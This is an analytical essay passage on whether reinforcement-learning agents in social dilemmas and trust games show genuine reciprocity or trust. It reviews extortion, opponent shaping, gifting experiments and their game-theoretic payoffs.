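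An older reply to egoism is that people can get satisfaction from achieving an aim without satisfaction being the aim. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that people couldn't get pleasure from achieving their aims unless they wanted something besides pleasure. Joel Feinberg developed the point in his essay *Psychological Egoism* with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to save some piglets from drowning. Lincoln then said he had acted selfishly, because he would have had no peace of mind if he had left them. Feinberg replied that leaving the piglets would have troubled Lincoln only because he already cared about them.

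This shows that the cleaner's reward doesn't prove it is selfish, but not that the cleaner is altruistic. The comparison with Lincoln fails because his relief was evidence of concern, since he wouldn't have felt it if he hadn't cared. The cleaner gets an eighth of a point for a co-player's apple because of a formula, whatever is going on inside its network. Lincoln's concern also came before his satisfaction, whereas the cleaner's reward came first and shaped whatever aims it has.

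Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), accept the distinction between an aim and the satisfaction it brings, but deny that Butler's argument refutes egoism, because a person might want to help only as a means to feeling good. They instead use evolution to argue against egoism. A parent who wants a child to do well for the child's own sake is likely to be a more reliable caregiver than one who helps only to feel better, because the link between the child's welfare and the parent's feelings can fail. The corresponding question about the cleaner is whether its policy responds to how its co-players are doing or to its own expected reward. Training could have favored either, since the two rose and fell together.

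Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent need not seek reward or even represent it, contrary to an assumption behind much of this debate. He described reward as a signal that changes the agent's network during training, so what the agent pursues, if anything, depends on which computations the reward strengthened. On this view, the cleaner might respond to waste in the river, the number of apples, its co-players' success or its own expected reward. Any of these could lead it to keep cleaning in the game it was trained on.

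If the researchers froze the cleaner's network and then stopped giving the cleaner its share of the apples, its behavior would not change unless the reward was also an input to the network. Wang and colleagues' agents did receive their latest rewards as an input, so their policies could have come to depend on those rewards. The role of reward also depends on the learning method. A Q-learning agent, like the helper in the grid world, picks the action with the highest estimated return, so expected reward directly affects its choices. In actor-critic methods, the estimate of return helps to train the policy, which can then act without it. Turner's argument does not rule out agents that aim at reward, and he made an exception for designs that explicitly plan to maximize it.

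His view is the most useful of the three for these agents because it turns a dispute about definitions into a question that experiments can address. For example, the researchers could block the cleaner's co-players from reaching the apples while leaving the river as it was. If the frozen policy kept cleaning as before, it would probably be responding to waste rather than to anyone's benefit. If it stopped, it might be tracking either its co-players' success or its own share. To find out which, the researchers would have to train it with two visibly marked groups of co-players, one that shared apples with it and one that didn't. If the cleaner learned the difference but still worked just as hard for those that gave it nothing, it would be much harder to describe it as working for its share.

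## When is conditional cooperation reciprocity?

An agent that cleans a river helps all its co-players, including those that never clean. Other agents cooperate only with co-players that cooperate, and stop when a co-player defects. Researchers call this reciprocity, a word that in everyday use suggests gratitude or loyalty. But a player that cares only about its own reward may behave the same way, to avoid retaliation that would reduce that reward.

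### Reciprocity as a strategy and as a preference

A café owner who gives a regular customer a free coffee may only want the customer to come back. Economists call this strategic or weak reciprocity, since the favor benefits the giver later. A tourist who tips a helpful waiter on the last day of a trip can expect nothing in return. This is strong reciprocity, a preference for returning kindness even when doing so leaves the person worse off overall. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* explains that strong reciprocity appears even in anonymous games that people play only once, where returning kindness can't bring a future reward.

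When people deal with each other repeatedly, it is hard to tell whether they cooperate to return past favors or to gain future ones. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) studied this in a game that pairs of players repeated for an indefinite number of periods. In each period, each player drew a random payoff, and both got nothing unless both approved. The two payoffs added up to more than zero, but one could be negative. A player might approve a loss out of altruism, to return an earlier favor, or in the hope of a later one. The results mostly fitted selfish, forward-looking behavior, although past kindness also had a subtler effect.

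### Why selfish players return favors

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation might give each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the cooperator with −1. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one. The co-player cooperates with probability $p_c$ if the player has just cooperated and $p_d$ if it has just defected. Cooperating still costs 1, but it raises the chance of receiving 2 in the next round by $p_c - p_d$. It therefore pays if

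$$2\,\delta\,(p_c - p_d) > 1$$

The best-known conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Against it, $p_c$ is 1 and $p_d$ is 0, so cooperating earns more than defecting if δ is above one half. At δ = 0.9, a player that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 10 on average, while one that always defects earns 2. If both players use tit-for-tat, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and the calculation does not include the other player's welfare.

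The uncertain ending matters because, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes, mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players know how many rounds there will be. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the endless game, because a player that cooperates alone does worse. Selfish learners usually end up in mutual defection. The theory shows that they could sustain cooperation once they reached it, but it does not explain how they would reach it.

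### Extortion

One answer starts from an unpleasant discovery. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can force an unfair division of the rewards on another. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the players' average payoffs per round and P is the payoff for mutual defection, an extortionate strategy for player X guarantees that

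$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

whatever Y does. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1, so X's gain over mutual defection is always χ times Y's.

With the payoffs above, X can do this by never cooperating after Y has defected and cooperating 80 percent of the time after Y has cooperated. If Y cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds, X cooperates in 0.8q of them, and the averages are

$$s_Y = 2(0.8q) - q = 0.6q \qquad\qquad s_X = 2q - 0.8q = 1.2q$$

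X gets twice as much as Y at every value of q. Y does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.6 per round instead of nothing. X then earns 1.2, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. A player that adjusts its behavior only to earn more will therefore end up always cooperating. Press and Dyson thought that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent could do better, presumably by withholding cooperation until X offered a fairer share.

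If X raised its 80 percent to 100, χ would be 1 and the strategy would be tit-for-tat. Extortion and fair reciprocity differ only in how often the player repays cooperation, so an observer could easily mistake an extorter for a fair reciprocator who sometimes forgets to repay it. People also give in to extortion. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where people played against computer programs, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one if the game was long enough and the people knew they were facing a computer.

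### Cooperation between extorters

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-interested agents learned to cooperate with one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly these payoffs. Each game lasted 100 rounds, which the researchers considered close enough to an endless game for the small networks they used. Every agent had its own network and learned only from its own reward. An observer would see two agents start warily, respond to each other and settle into cooperation. This appearance of goodwill is probably misleading, because the researchers trace the cooperation to attempts at exploitation.

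In the main experiment, a learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of co-player they faced. Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages to show why the agents ended up cooperating.

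1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to work out in the early rounds what its co-player was like and then to play the most profitable response. The network's weights did not change during a game, so the agent adapted through its memory of the rounds so far, which is called in-context learning.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Because the frozen agent always moved toward whatever paid best, the new agent could arrange matters so that cooperating on unfair terms paid best.
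3. They let two extorters play each other and continue learning. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next.

The example strategy from above shows why the third stage starts in the direction of cooperation. When two such extorters meet, each cooperates at most 80 percent of the time after the other has cooperated and never after a defection, so cooperation dies out and both end up with 0. Either could earn 0.6 per round by always cooperating, so both have a selfish reason to cooperate more. This incentive does not guarantee that they will end with fair terms, and in the experiment the outcome depended partly on the learning method. Extorters trained with a method that predicts how the game will continue moved to cooperation. Those trained with a standard actor-critic method also did so at first, but some pairs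 later fell back into mutual defection.

The researchers ran two ablations of the main experiment. In one, they told each agent at the start of the game who its co-player was, giving it either the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a marker for another learning agent. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies. Both changes led to mutual defection. An agent that liked cooperation in general would have had no reason to stop cooperating when told who its co-player was.

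The two ablations are not fully independent, because once a marker identifies other learning agents, a network can learn one way of playing against them and another against fixed strategies. Its games against other learners then resemble training without the mixed pool. Both results also fit a simpler account, in which the agents learn to cooperate from the fixed strategies that reward it and carry the habit over to co-players they can't identify. Among random strategies that depend only on the co-player's last move, about one in eight is responsive enough that cooperating with it earns more reward in a long game. Removing these strategies from the pool would show whether extortion is needed. Weis and colleagues do have evidence for the extortion account, since partly trained agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperation then increased. Under either account, self-interest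 is enough to explain the cooperation.

The agents' behavior toward the fixed strategies is better evidence of whether they were kind. When an agent found that its co-player did not respond as tit-for-tat would, it mostly defected. Against a co-player that cooperates 90 percent of the time regardless of what the agent does, defecting earns 1.8 per round and cooperating earns 0.8. Someone who liked to return kindness would have a reason to cooperate with such a generous co-player, but these agents had learned to exploit any co-player that couldn't retaliate.

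### Shaping what the other agent learns

The idea that an agent can profit from influencing how another learns is older. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for it, known as LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its policy, described by the numbers $\theta^1$, to increase its return $J^1$ against the co-player's current policy $\theta^2$. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

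$$J^1\left(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} J^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\right)$$

The second entry in the brackets is the co-player's policy after one learning step of size η. That step depends on what the first agent does, and the method accounts for this dependence. If the agent answers defection with defection, its co-player's next step will be toward cooperation, which benefits the agent. Researchers call this opponent shaping. According to the summary in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learn to play much like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found that accounting for the co-player's learning step was crucial.

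*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) aims to fix an inconsistency in LOLA. Each LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, meaning one that takes no account of anyone else's learning, but this is false when both agents use LOLA. Earlier work had called such agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without being shaped in return.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why two such agents cooperate. They developed agents that observe a co-player over many games and so see it learn. These agents extorted naive learners, but when two of them met, extortion turned into cooperation. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate reliably. Groups of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because no agent in them visibly learned from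 game to game. Weis and colleagues later showed that a single agent can both adapt within each game, as a naive learner would, and shape others through the slower changes to its weights.

LOLA offers a good test of this explanation. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the co-player's learning steps the agent looks ahead. With few steps, the simulated co-player stays close to the real one, which is also an extorter and hard to exploit, and the agents cooperate. With many steps, the simulated co-player comes to resemble a naive learner that has accepted unfair terms, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little. When the researchers froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner accepted unfair terms. The same selfish objective thus produced either fair cooperation or extortion, depending only on how far ahead the agents looked.

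The same agents also played CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can freeze each other for a while by "zapping". They got naive co-players to do significantly more of the cleaning. Those co-players still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, so a benefit to the other party doesn't rule out exploitation. When paired with other learning-aware agents, the agents divided the work more evenly and zapped less.

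### Agents with a reward for matching others

In those experiments, conditional cooperation came out of selfish training. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put it into the reward. They trained one self-interested agent, the innovator, together with one or more imitators. Besides its extrinsic reward, an imitator received

$$-\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

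where N is a fading total of how "nice" an agent's recent actions have been. In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the number of times an agent removed waste from the river in Cleanup. In the other, a network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own future return.

Groups with four imitators did much better in Cleanup than groups of selfish agents. In a typical game, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators joined it. The innovator had learned that if it stopped cleaning, the others would soon stop too.

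To test for reciprocity, Eccles and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the agents' actions and used it to measure how strongly each agent's behavior was linked to every other's. With the hand-made measure of niceness, the link from innovator to imitator scored 0.97, against about 0.3 between other agents. With the learned measure, it scored 0.35 against about 0.2, which is much weaker evidence. These scores reflect how much one agent's behavior helps to predict another's, so they can't show what an imitator would have done if the innovator had acted differently. In an ablation, imitators that only copied the innovator's typical actions, with no reward for matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents.

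The researchers also had several copies of a trained innovator play and learn together without any imitators. Contributions fell quickly because the innovator's cooperation was strategic and there were no imitators to reward it.

The imitators, by contrast, have a social preference by design, and it may lead them to give up apples in order to clean. This preference is closer to conformity than to a wish to repay someone, because the reward discourages an imitator from being kinder than the innovator as much as from being less kind. If the innovator's total is 10, for example, an imitator gets a penalty of 16 whether its own total is 6 or 14.

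### Cooperation from an agent's own reward

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, presented agents that cooperate without ever observing a co-player's reward. Each agent learns the function Q, its estimate of its own return for each pair of actions. It then chooses its actions to increase

$$Q(\text{own action},\ \text{co-player's action}) + \alpha\, Q(\text{co-player's action},\ \text{own action})$$

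The second term estimates what the agent would earn in its co-player's place, using a prediction of how the co-player will act.

"Without shared rewards" accurately describes the agents' information, but their objective still gives weight α to an estimate of the co-player's return. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4, so cooperating is better if α is above one third. The reward-exchange contracts of Willis and colleagues require the same ratio in this game, with each agent passing on a quarter of its reward and keeping three quarters.

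An agent with this objective alone is easy to exploit. Against a selfish agent trained with a standard method, it averaged a reward of 0.7, while the selfish agent averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second policy that subtracts the swapped term, which amounts to spite, and wrote a rule for switching between the two. When the co-player's behavior has reduced the agent's reward by more than a set amount, the agent uses the spiteful policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperating. With this rule, the pair's joint reward rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, whereas two of the selfish agents playing each other earned 2. In CleanUp-Lite, the rule led to far more zapping than occurred between two purely cooperative agents, without any clear gain for the pair.

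The researchers wrote the reciprocity into this agent by hand. Cooperation emerged in its selfish co-player, which had no term for another agent's reward and learned to cooperate because defecting had begun to reduce its own reward.

### Loyalties that change from game to game

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents social preferences during training and removed those preferences for testing. At the start of each training game, a random draw determined how much of their reward the agents shared. Each agent saw only a noisy version of the result, with its own level of noise. An agent often couldn't tell whether its co-player was a friend, but the co-player might know more and act accordingly, so the agent earned more reward by following the co-player's lead.

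Baker tested the agents in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with no reward sharing and no uncertainty about it. Agents trained only on their own reward defected, while Baker's agents cooperated with one another. To check whether they would cooperate with anybody, Baker paired them with a program that always defected and one that always cooperated. They defected more against the first. This is a direct test of conditional behavior, because only the co-player changed. In one comparison, however, a single extra defection was enough for Baker to label a policy reciprocal.

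The ablations support the explanation. When both agents saw the same noisy information, they both ended up defecting. When their information was equally noisy but the values they saw differed, they learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a program that always defected. They learned reciprocity only when one agent knew more than the other about their relationship.

These agents earned 2 per round with a co-player that always cooperated, although they could have taken 4 by defecting. Kindness, which the agents of Weis and colleagues lacked, would explain this restraint, but caution explains it equally well. As long as nobody defects, an agent can't distinguish a co-player that always cooperates from one that would retaliate, and it can find out only by defecting, which risks ending the cooperation.

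### A measure called "care"

Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, added neither a social preference nor a rule for reciprocating. Four agents each ran a station on a supply chain and earned 1 for every item they processed there. After each item, the station had a 25 percent chance of breaking down, and repairing it took two agents. The researchers called a repair of another agent's station "care" and recorded who cared for whom in a table, C. Their measure of reciprocity compares the symmetric part of the table with the rest:

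$$S = \frac{\|C_{\text{sym}}\| - \|C_{\text{anti}}\|}{\|C_{\text{sym}}\| + \|C_{\text{anti}}\|} \qquad C_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac12(C + C^{\mathsf T}), \quad C_{\text{anti}} = \tfrac12(C - C^{\mathsf T})$$

If two agents each repair the other's stations ten times, they score 1. If one makes ten repairs and the other makes five, they score 0.5, and if only one of them helps, they score 0.

Agents first learned to care for each other out of self-interest. In a typical run, the second agent in the chain learned to repair the first agent's station because otherwise no items reached it. The first agent then learned to return the help, since the second had a reason to keep helping only while its own station worked. The third and fourth agents later developed a similar arrangement. When stations repaired themselves, reciprocity fell considerably. Agents that always had the same place in the chain never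 learned to care for each other.

A high score can't show that either agent's help depends on the other's, because two agents that repaired every broken station they saw would also score 1. Bakker and colleagues therefore ran a separate test for strict tit-for-tat. They replaced the third agent with one that had never learned to help and had been trained where stations quickly repaired themselves. The fourth agent then stopped repairing the replacement's station.

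This shows that the fourth agent's help was conditional, but not what it depended on. When the neighbor was unhelpful, the fourth agent's own station stayed broken, so the agent gained nothing from making items flow there. It may have been responding to the state of its station rather than to how the neighbor had treated it. If somebody else repaired the station while the neighbor remained unhelpful, a selfish agent would have reason to resume its repairs, but an agent that was repaying its neighbor would not.

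### Does any agent return a favor at a cost?

The most direct way to establish that an agent's behavior is conditional is to change its co-player and observe how it responds. Weis and colleagues, Baker, and Bakker and colleagues all did this, and their results leave little doubt that the agents cooperated conditionally. The evidence is less direct for the imitator agents in the work of Eccles and colleagues, but the reward those agents received gives good reason to expect that they cooperated conditionally too.

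To detect a preference for returning kindness, experimenters need a different test, in which the agent has something to repay and nothing more to gain. They can arrange this with people by not telling them in advance about a later interaction. In *You always meet twice*, some participants knew that they would meet their partner again, while others did not expect the second meeting.

One of Baker's experiments comes close to this. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while all three could see every move. Baker kept one agent out until the last step, then matched it with a program that had either always cooperated or always defected. The agent usually responded in kind, although the program had never helped or harmed it. But training games had ended at random, so the agent could not tell that this one was about to end and that a good reputation would no longer be useful.

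None of these researchers set out to test for reciprocity, which would mean training agents in games with a clearly marked last round and seeing what they do there. Baker notes that a learner facing tit-for-tat in a game of fixed length will cooperate until the final step, and a selfish agent should then defect even on a co-player that has cooperated throughout. An agent that still cooperated after enough training to discover the gain from defecting would be giving up reward to return kindness. The imitators would be the best candidates, because their reward can make it worthwhile to give up apples to match a helpful innovator, but that preference would come from their designers rather than from learning to cooperate.

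Even a positive result would not establish the motive. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* points out that people who give something up to reciprocate may do so for their own benefit, and that their choices reveal a preference but almost nothing about why they have it.

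## When does giving or relying on others amount to trust?

An agent that reciprocates can wait to see how its co-player behaves, but someone has to go first and risk getting nothing back. The first mover trusts its co-player if it accepts this risk because it expects the co-player to act well. Papers on learning agents often use "trust" more loosely, for almost any policy of giving that turns out to increase the giver's reward.

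### The trust game

Economists study trust with a two-player game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. A sender receives some money and decides how much to pass to a receiver. The experimenter multiplies that amount, by three in the original version, and the receiver decides how much to return. Suppose the sender starts with 1 and passes on all of it, so the receiver gets 3. Both end up with 1.5 if the receiver returns half, but the sender ends up with nothing if the receiver keeps everything.

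In a single anonymous round, a selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender that foresees this sends nothing. In experiments with people, however, senders pass on about half of their money on average, and receivers return about 37 percent of what they get. With a multiplier of three, the sender gets back 1.11 for each unit sent, so sending roughly breaks even.

A sender may send for reasons other than trust in the receiver. It may have learned that sending increases its reward, as one learns that a vending machine works. It may like gambling, or it may want the receiver to have the money. An agent that gives equal weight to both players' rewards would send its 1 even if it were certain to get nothing back, because it would lose 0.5 in subjective reward and gain 1.5. The economist James Cox separated such motives in people by using control games, including one in which the receiver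 could not return anything.

### Expected payoffs, appetite for risk and a variable called trust

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, trained a sender against a scripted receiver. In the simplest case, the receiver returns a fraction α of its money with probability p and otherwise returns nothing. If K is the multiplier, a sender that passes on a fraction r of its endowment gains on average

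$$(\alpha\, p\, K - 1)\, r$$

times that endowment. It should send everything if αpK is above 1 and nothing if it is below. The trained senders learned to do just that, and the paper calls sending everything "complete trust". In one test, the receiver returned all its money half the time and kept all of it the other half. With K = 3, αpK is 1.5, so the agent learned to send everything to a receiver that cheated it every other time. It would have learned the same policy from betting on a coin with the same odds.

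Differences in sending may also reflect differences in attitude to loss. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, simulated 240 investors, who play the sender's part, and 120 trustees, who play the receiver's. An investor gains m/2 − 1 if the trustee is trustworthy and loses 1 if it isn't, where m is the multiplier. Each investor also has a weight λ on losses: 2 for risk-averse investors, 1 for neutral ones and 0.5 for risk-seeking ones. If an investor thinks the trustee is trustworthy with probability p, investing for a single round is worthwhile when

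$$p\left(\tfrac{m}{2}-1\right) > \lambda(1-p)$$

With a multiplier of 4, the risk-averse investor needs p above two thirds, the risk-neutral one above a half and the risk-seeking one above a third. If all three put p at 0.45, only the risk-seeking investor invests, although the others think equally well of the trustee. In the simulations, risk-seeking investors led the rise in successful investments as the multiplier increased, and the other types followed in the order the one-round thresholds predicted.

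Agents can even invest more because they know less. Guo and colleagues gave their agents a public signal about the state of the environment. In one comparison, the signal changed while the payoffs stayed fixed, and successful investments rose by 1.08 percentage points. When the signal reaches a new level, the agents have no learned values for it, so they choose at random and invest half the time. If they had been investing less than half the time before, this probably explains the increase.

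Some designers put a variable called trust into the agent. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, update it at each step by

$$\Delta T = \alpha\, s - \beta\, d + \gamma\,(\bar T - T)$$

where s measures how favorable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or dissatisfaction, and $\bar T$ is a long-run average of the variable. The weights α, β and γ set how strongly each counts. The variable influences how much an agent explores and which actions it takes. In a game where agents harvest a shared resource, agents with this variable had fewer conflicts and left more of the resource than agents without it.

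The update doesn't require information about who the co-players are or what they did. In another of the games, a platform of food descends through a tower, and each agent eats before the agents below. If an agent's variable falls when little food arrives, it will fall whether the agents above were greedy or the platform started half empty. The variable records how well things have been going for the agent, which is useful for deciding how cautiously to act, but it isn't an expectation about how anyone will behave.

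### When both players learn

In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two Q-learning agents take turns as sender and receiver. A separate table for each role held a value for every action after every possible outcome of the previous round. The agents updated these values by the usual Q-learning rule, using only their own payoffs and a learning rate that determines how quickly new experience overwrites old. In the main experiments, the sender passed on all its money or none, any money sent was tripled, and the receiver returned half or nothing.

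Sending and returning became the dominant strategy when the learning rate was low (for example, 0.1) and the discount factor was high (for example, 0.9). Agents forgot what they had learned in earlier rounds too quickly with a learning rate of 0.9, and gave too little weight to future rounds with a discount factor of 0.1. Frequent random actions also reduced cooperation.

At first, receivers kept the money because that paid more in the current round, and senders stopped sending it. After about 100 rounds, choosing to keep the money no longer had an advantage because senders weren't sending any. Receivers then began choosing to return money, senders responded by sending it, and each behavior made the other more profitable. In the end, senders sent money after a round in which the receiver had chosen to return it and withheld it after a betrayal.

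This recovery may depend on an unusual feature of the simulation. The receiver chooses between returning and keeping even when the sender has sent nothing, and the sender sees the choice. A receiver can therefore win back a sender without giving anything up, which a person with nothing to return could not do.

The experiment shows that selfish learners can arrive at sending and returning from their own experience, without a reputation system or successful neighbors to imitate. It does not show that they do more than track expected payoffs, since each agent picks the action with the higher estimated return to itself. As one would expect, senders sent only if the agreed return at least covered what they had sent. But receivers stopped returning when they had to give back more than about 80 percent, even though they would still have earned something. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a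 desire for a fair division and conclude that trustworthiness builds on fairness.

The receiver's own payoff explains this just as well. A receiver that returns half of 3 earns 1.5 per round, so two rounds of returning earn as much as one betrayal. If it returns 80 percent, it earns only 0.6 per round and needs five rounds to earn as much. As the required return goes up, the receiver gains less from getting the sender to keep sending.

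### Giving away reward

Other experiments let agents hand reward to one another. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) added a gift beam to the early version of Harvest, in which agents can also remove one another from play for 25 steps. Each gift divided a reward of 1 among all the agents in range. In one scheme, the giver lost the 1 it gave. In two others, the giver lost nothing because gifts came from a budget it couldn't spend on itself. One of these set the budget at 40 per episode, and the other added 1 to it for every two apples the agent ate.

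Only the groups whose gifts came out of the giver's own reward avoided the collapse of the apple stock. Groups whose gifts took nothing from the giver did as badly as groups with no gift beam. Generosity probably doesn't explain the difference, because giving fell toward zero under all three schemes. Lupu and Precup trace much of the benefit to shooting. Early in training, agents act largely at random, so they often give by accident and lose reward whenever another agent is in range. They can avoid this loss by using the other beam to shoot nearby agents, which removes them. These agents therefore learned to aim before the apples became scarce, and were better prepared to reduce the number of harvesters once they did.

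The researchers also tested the trained agents with both beams disabled. All groups eventually harvested too greedily to sustain the apples, but for part of training, agents from the costly scheme left more isolated apples than the others. Lupu and Precup believe these agents had used gifts to encourage one another to hold back, and point out that the rate of giving leveled off during the same period. A more direct test would check whether gifts went to agents that had just left an apple alone. Lupu and Precup also call the costly gifts altruistic, because the giver voluntarily takes a loss so that another agent gains. Accidental gifts early in training hardly fit that description, and the agents mostly stopped giving as they learned.

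Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied costly gifts in a two-agent Stag Hunt. Each agent gets 2 if both hunt and 1 if it forages, while an agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version of the game. Whichever action it chooses, an agent can also give the other agent 10. They proved that in a one-shot game an agent always does better by not giving, so no agent gives in a pure equilibrium. Yet the option to give often changed what the agents learned. The table shows the share of 1,024 training runs that ended with both agents hunting.

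| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone loses 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Ten rounds, hunting alone loses 6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Wang and colleagues say that gifts early in training reduce the risk of hunting, but this is doubtful in the one-shot game. Both agents choose at the same moment, so a partner's gift adds 10 whether the agent hunted or foraged, and the average difference in payoff between the two choices stays the same. Gifts do add noise, because an agent that happens to receive 10 just after hunting alone may overestimate the value of hunting. Noise would also be consistent with the similar success rates with gifts at all three levels of risk. Replacing the gifts with random gains and losses of the same size would show whether giving matters.

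Transfers can also serve as payment for help. In *History Matters* (2026), two Q-learning agents took turns having the chance to help each other. Both helped at every opportunity with money transfers, but learned to refuse without them.

### Leaving something for others

A giver can also leave something behind without being seen. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents in a small grid with one key and a door for each agent. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 if both doors open. For that to happen, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its co-player left it there.

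An agent that has opened its door no longer needs the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it and may earn another reward of 1. Malenfant and Richards nevertheless call such acts altruistic and list "Trust" among the paper's keywords.

Even so, all nine learning algorithms tested did worse than random play at opening both doors. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Agents trained with a plain actor-critic method began to succeed when they could also see their own last action. Their success nearly disappeared when the researchers gave them their last eight actions in scrambled order. The agents had lacked information about their own actions, and they learned to leave the key without finding out anything new about their partner.

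The agents also left the key only when doing so was rewarded. When the researchers removed the shared reward, training no longer produced any joint success. They had also developed an extra training term that made cooperation more reliable. When they reversed its sign, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it.

In Mazzolini and Celani (2019), *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing*, giving does immediately leave the giver with less food. The model is inspired by vampire bats, which share blood with roost-mates that have failed to feed. In each round, one of two players is chosen at random to gather food. A healthy player gathers an amount R and either splits it equally or keeps the larger share, $\tfrac{R}{2}(1+\delta)$. Sharing equally therefore leaves the gatherer with Rδ/2 less. A player that gets too little becomes exhausted,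 and if it is chosen to gather next, neither player eats and both stay exhausted permanently.

Mazzolini and Celani calculated the best strategy for players that care only about their own food. If both are equally likely to gather, equal sharing is best when the discount factor satisfies

$$\gamma > \frac{2\delta}{1+2\delta}$$

If the selfish option is to keep three quarters, δ is 0.5 and γ must be above 0.5, which means more than two expected rounds. The giver feeds its partner because the partner is useful to it, as a horse is to a farmer. If one player gathers much more often than the other, the best strategies can be for the frequent gatherer to keep the larger share and for its partner to split equally, because most of the partner's food comes from what the frequent gatherer leaves it.

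The giving stops when it no longer affects future meals. When food is so plentiful that even the smaller share keeps the partner healthy, the best strategy is to keep the larger share. The same is true when food is so scarce that half is not enough, or when health depends only on chance. A player that wished its partner well would still have a reason to share when food is plentiful, since the partner would get more to eat.

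### What "trust" would add

Describing an agent as trusting adds something to saying that it expects a good return only if the description helps predict behavior that the expected return doesn't. For an act to involve trust, the co-player must at least be able to make the agent worse off. An agent that drops a key it no longer needs doesn't take that risk.

The agent's expectation must also be about the co-player's conduct, which the payoff doesn't always reflect. Suppose a receiver visibly chooses to return the money but a fault destroys it on the way. A sender that only tracks its winnings will become less willing to send, while one that trusts the receiver has no reason to think worse of it. Guo and colleagues' investors come closest to meeting this condition. Each investor has a running record of how often each trustee acted well toward it, separate from its own winnings, and can learn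 to invest only in trustees with good records. However, the designers supplied the record, and the investor learns only what the record predicts about payoffs in this one game.

Trust in somebody usually carries over to new situations. A person who gets money back from a stranger may also be more willing to leave a bag with them. To test for this in agents, experimenters could train a sender with one reliable receiver and one unreliable one, then put all three in a different game where the sender must rely on one of the receivers. If the sender favored the reliable one before learning what either would do there, payoffs learned in the new game would be unlikely to explain the choice. The agents in the experiments above learned each game separately, so the results can't show whether expectations about a co-player would carry over.

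Even then, experimenters would have to check that the sender turned down a lottery with worse odds and stopped sending when the receiver couldn't return anything. The first check guards against mistaking a taste for risk for trust, and the second guards against mistaking a wish to benefit the receiver for trust. Leaving a co-player unsupervised is weaker evidence, because an agent may stop checking simply to avoid monitoring costs. *Trust or Check* (2026), a study of users' trust in AI systems, identifies these costs as one influence on how that trust develops.

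## Can a motive be inferred from behavior alone?

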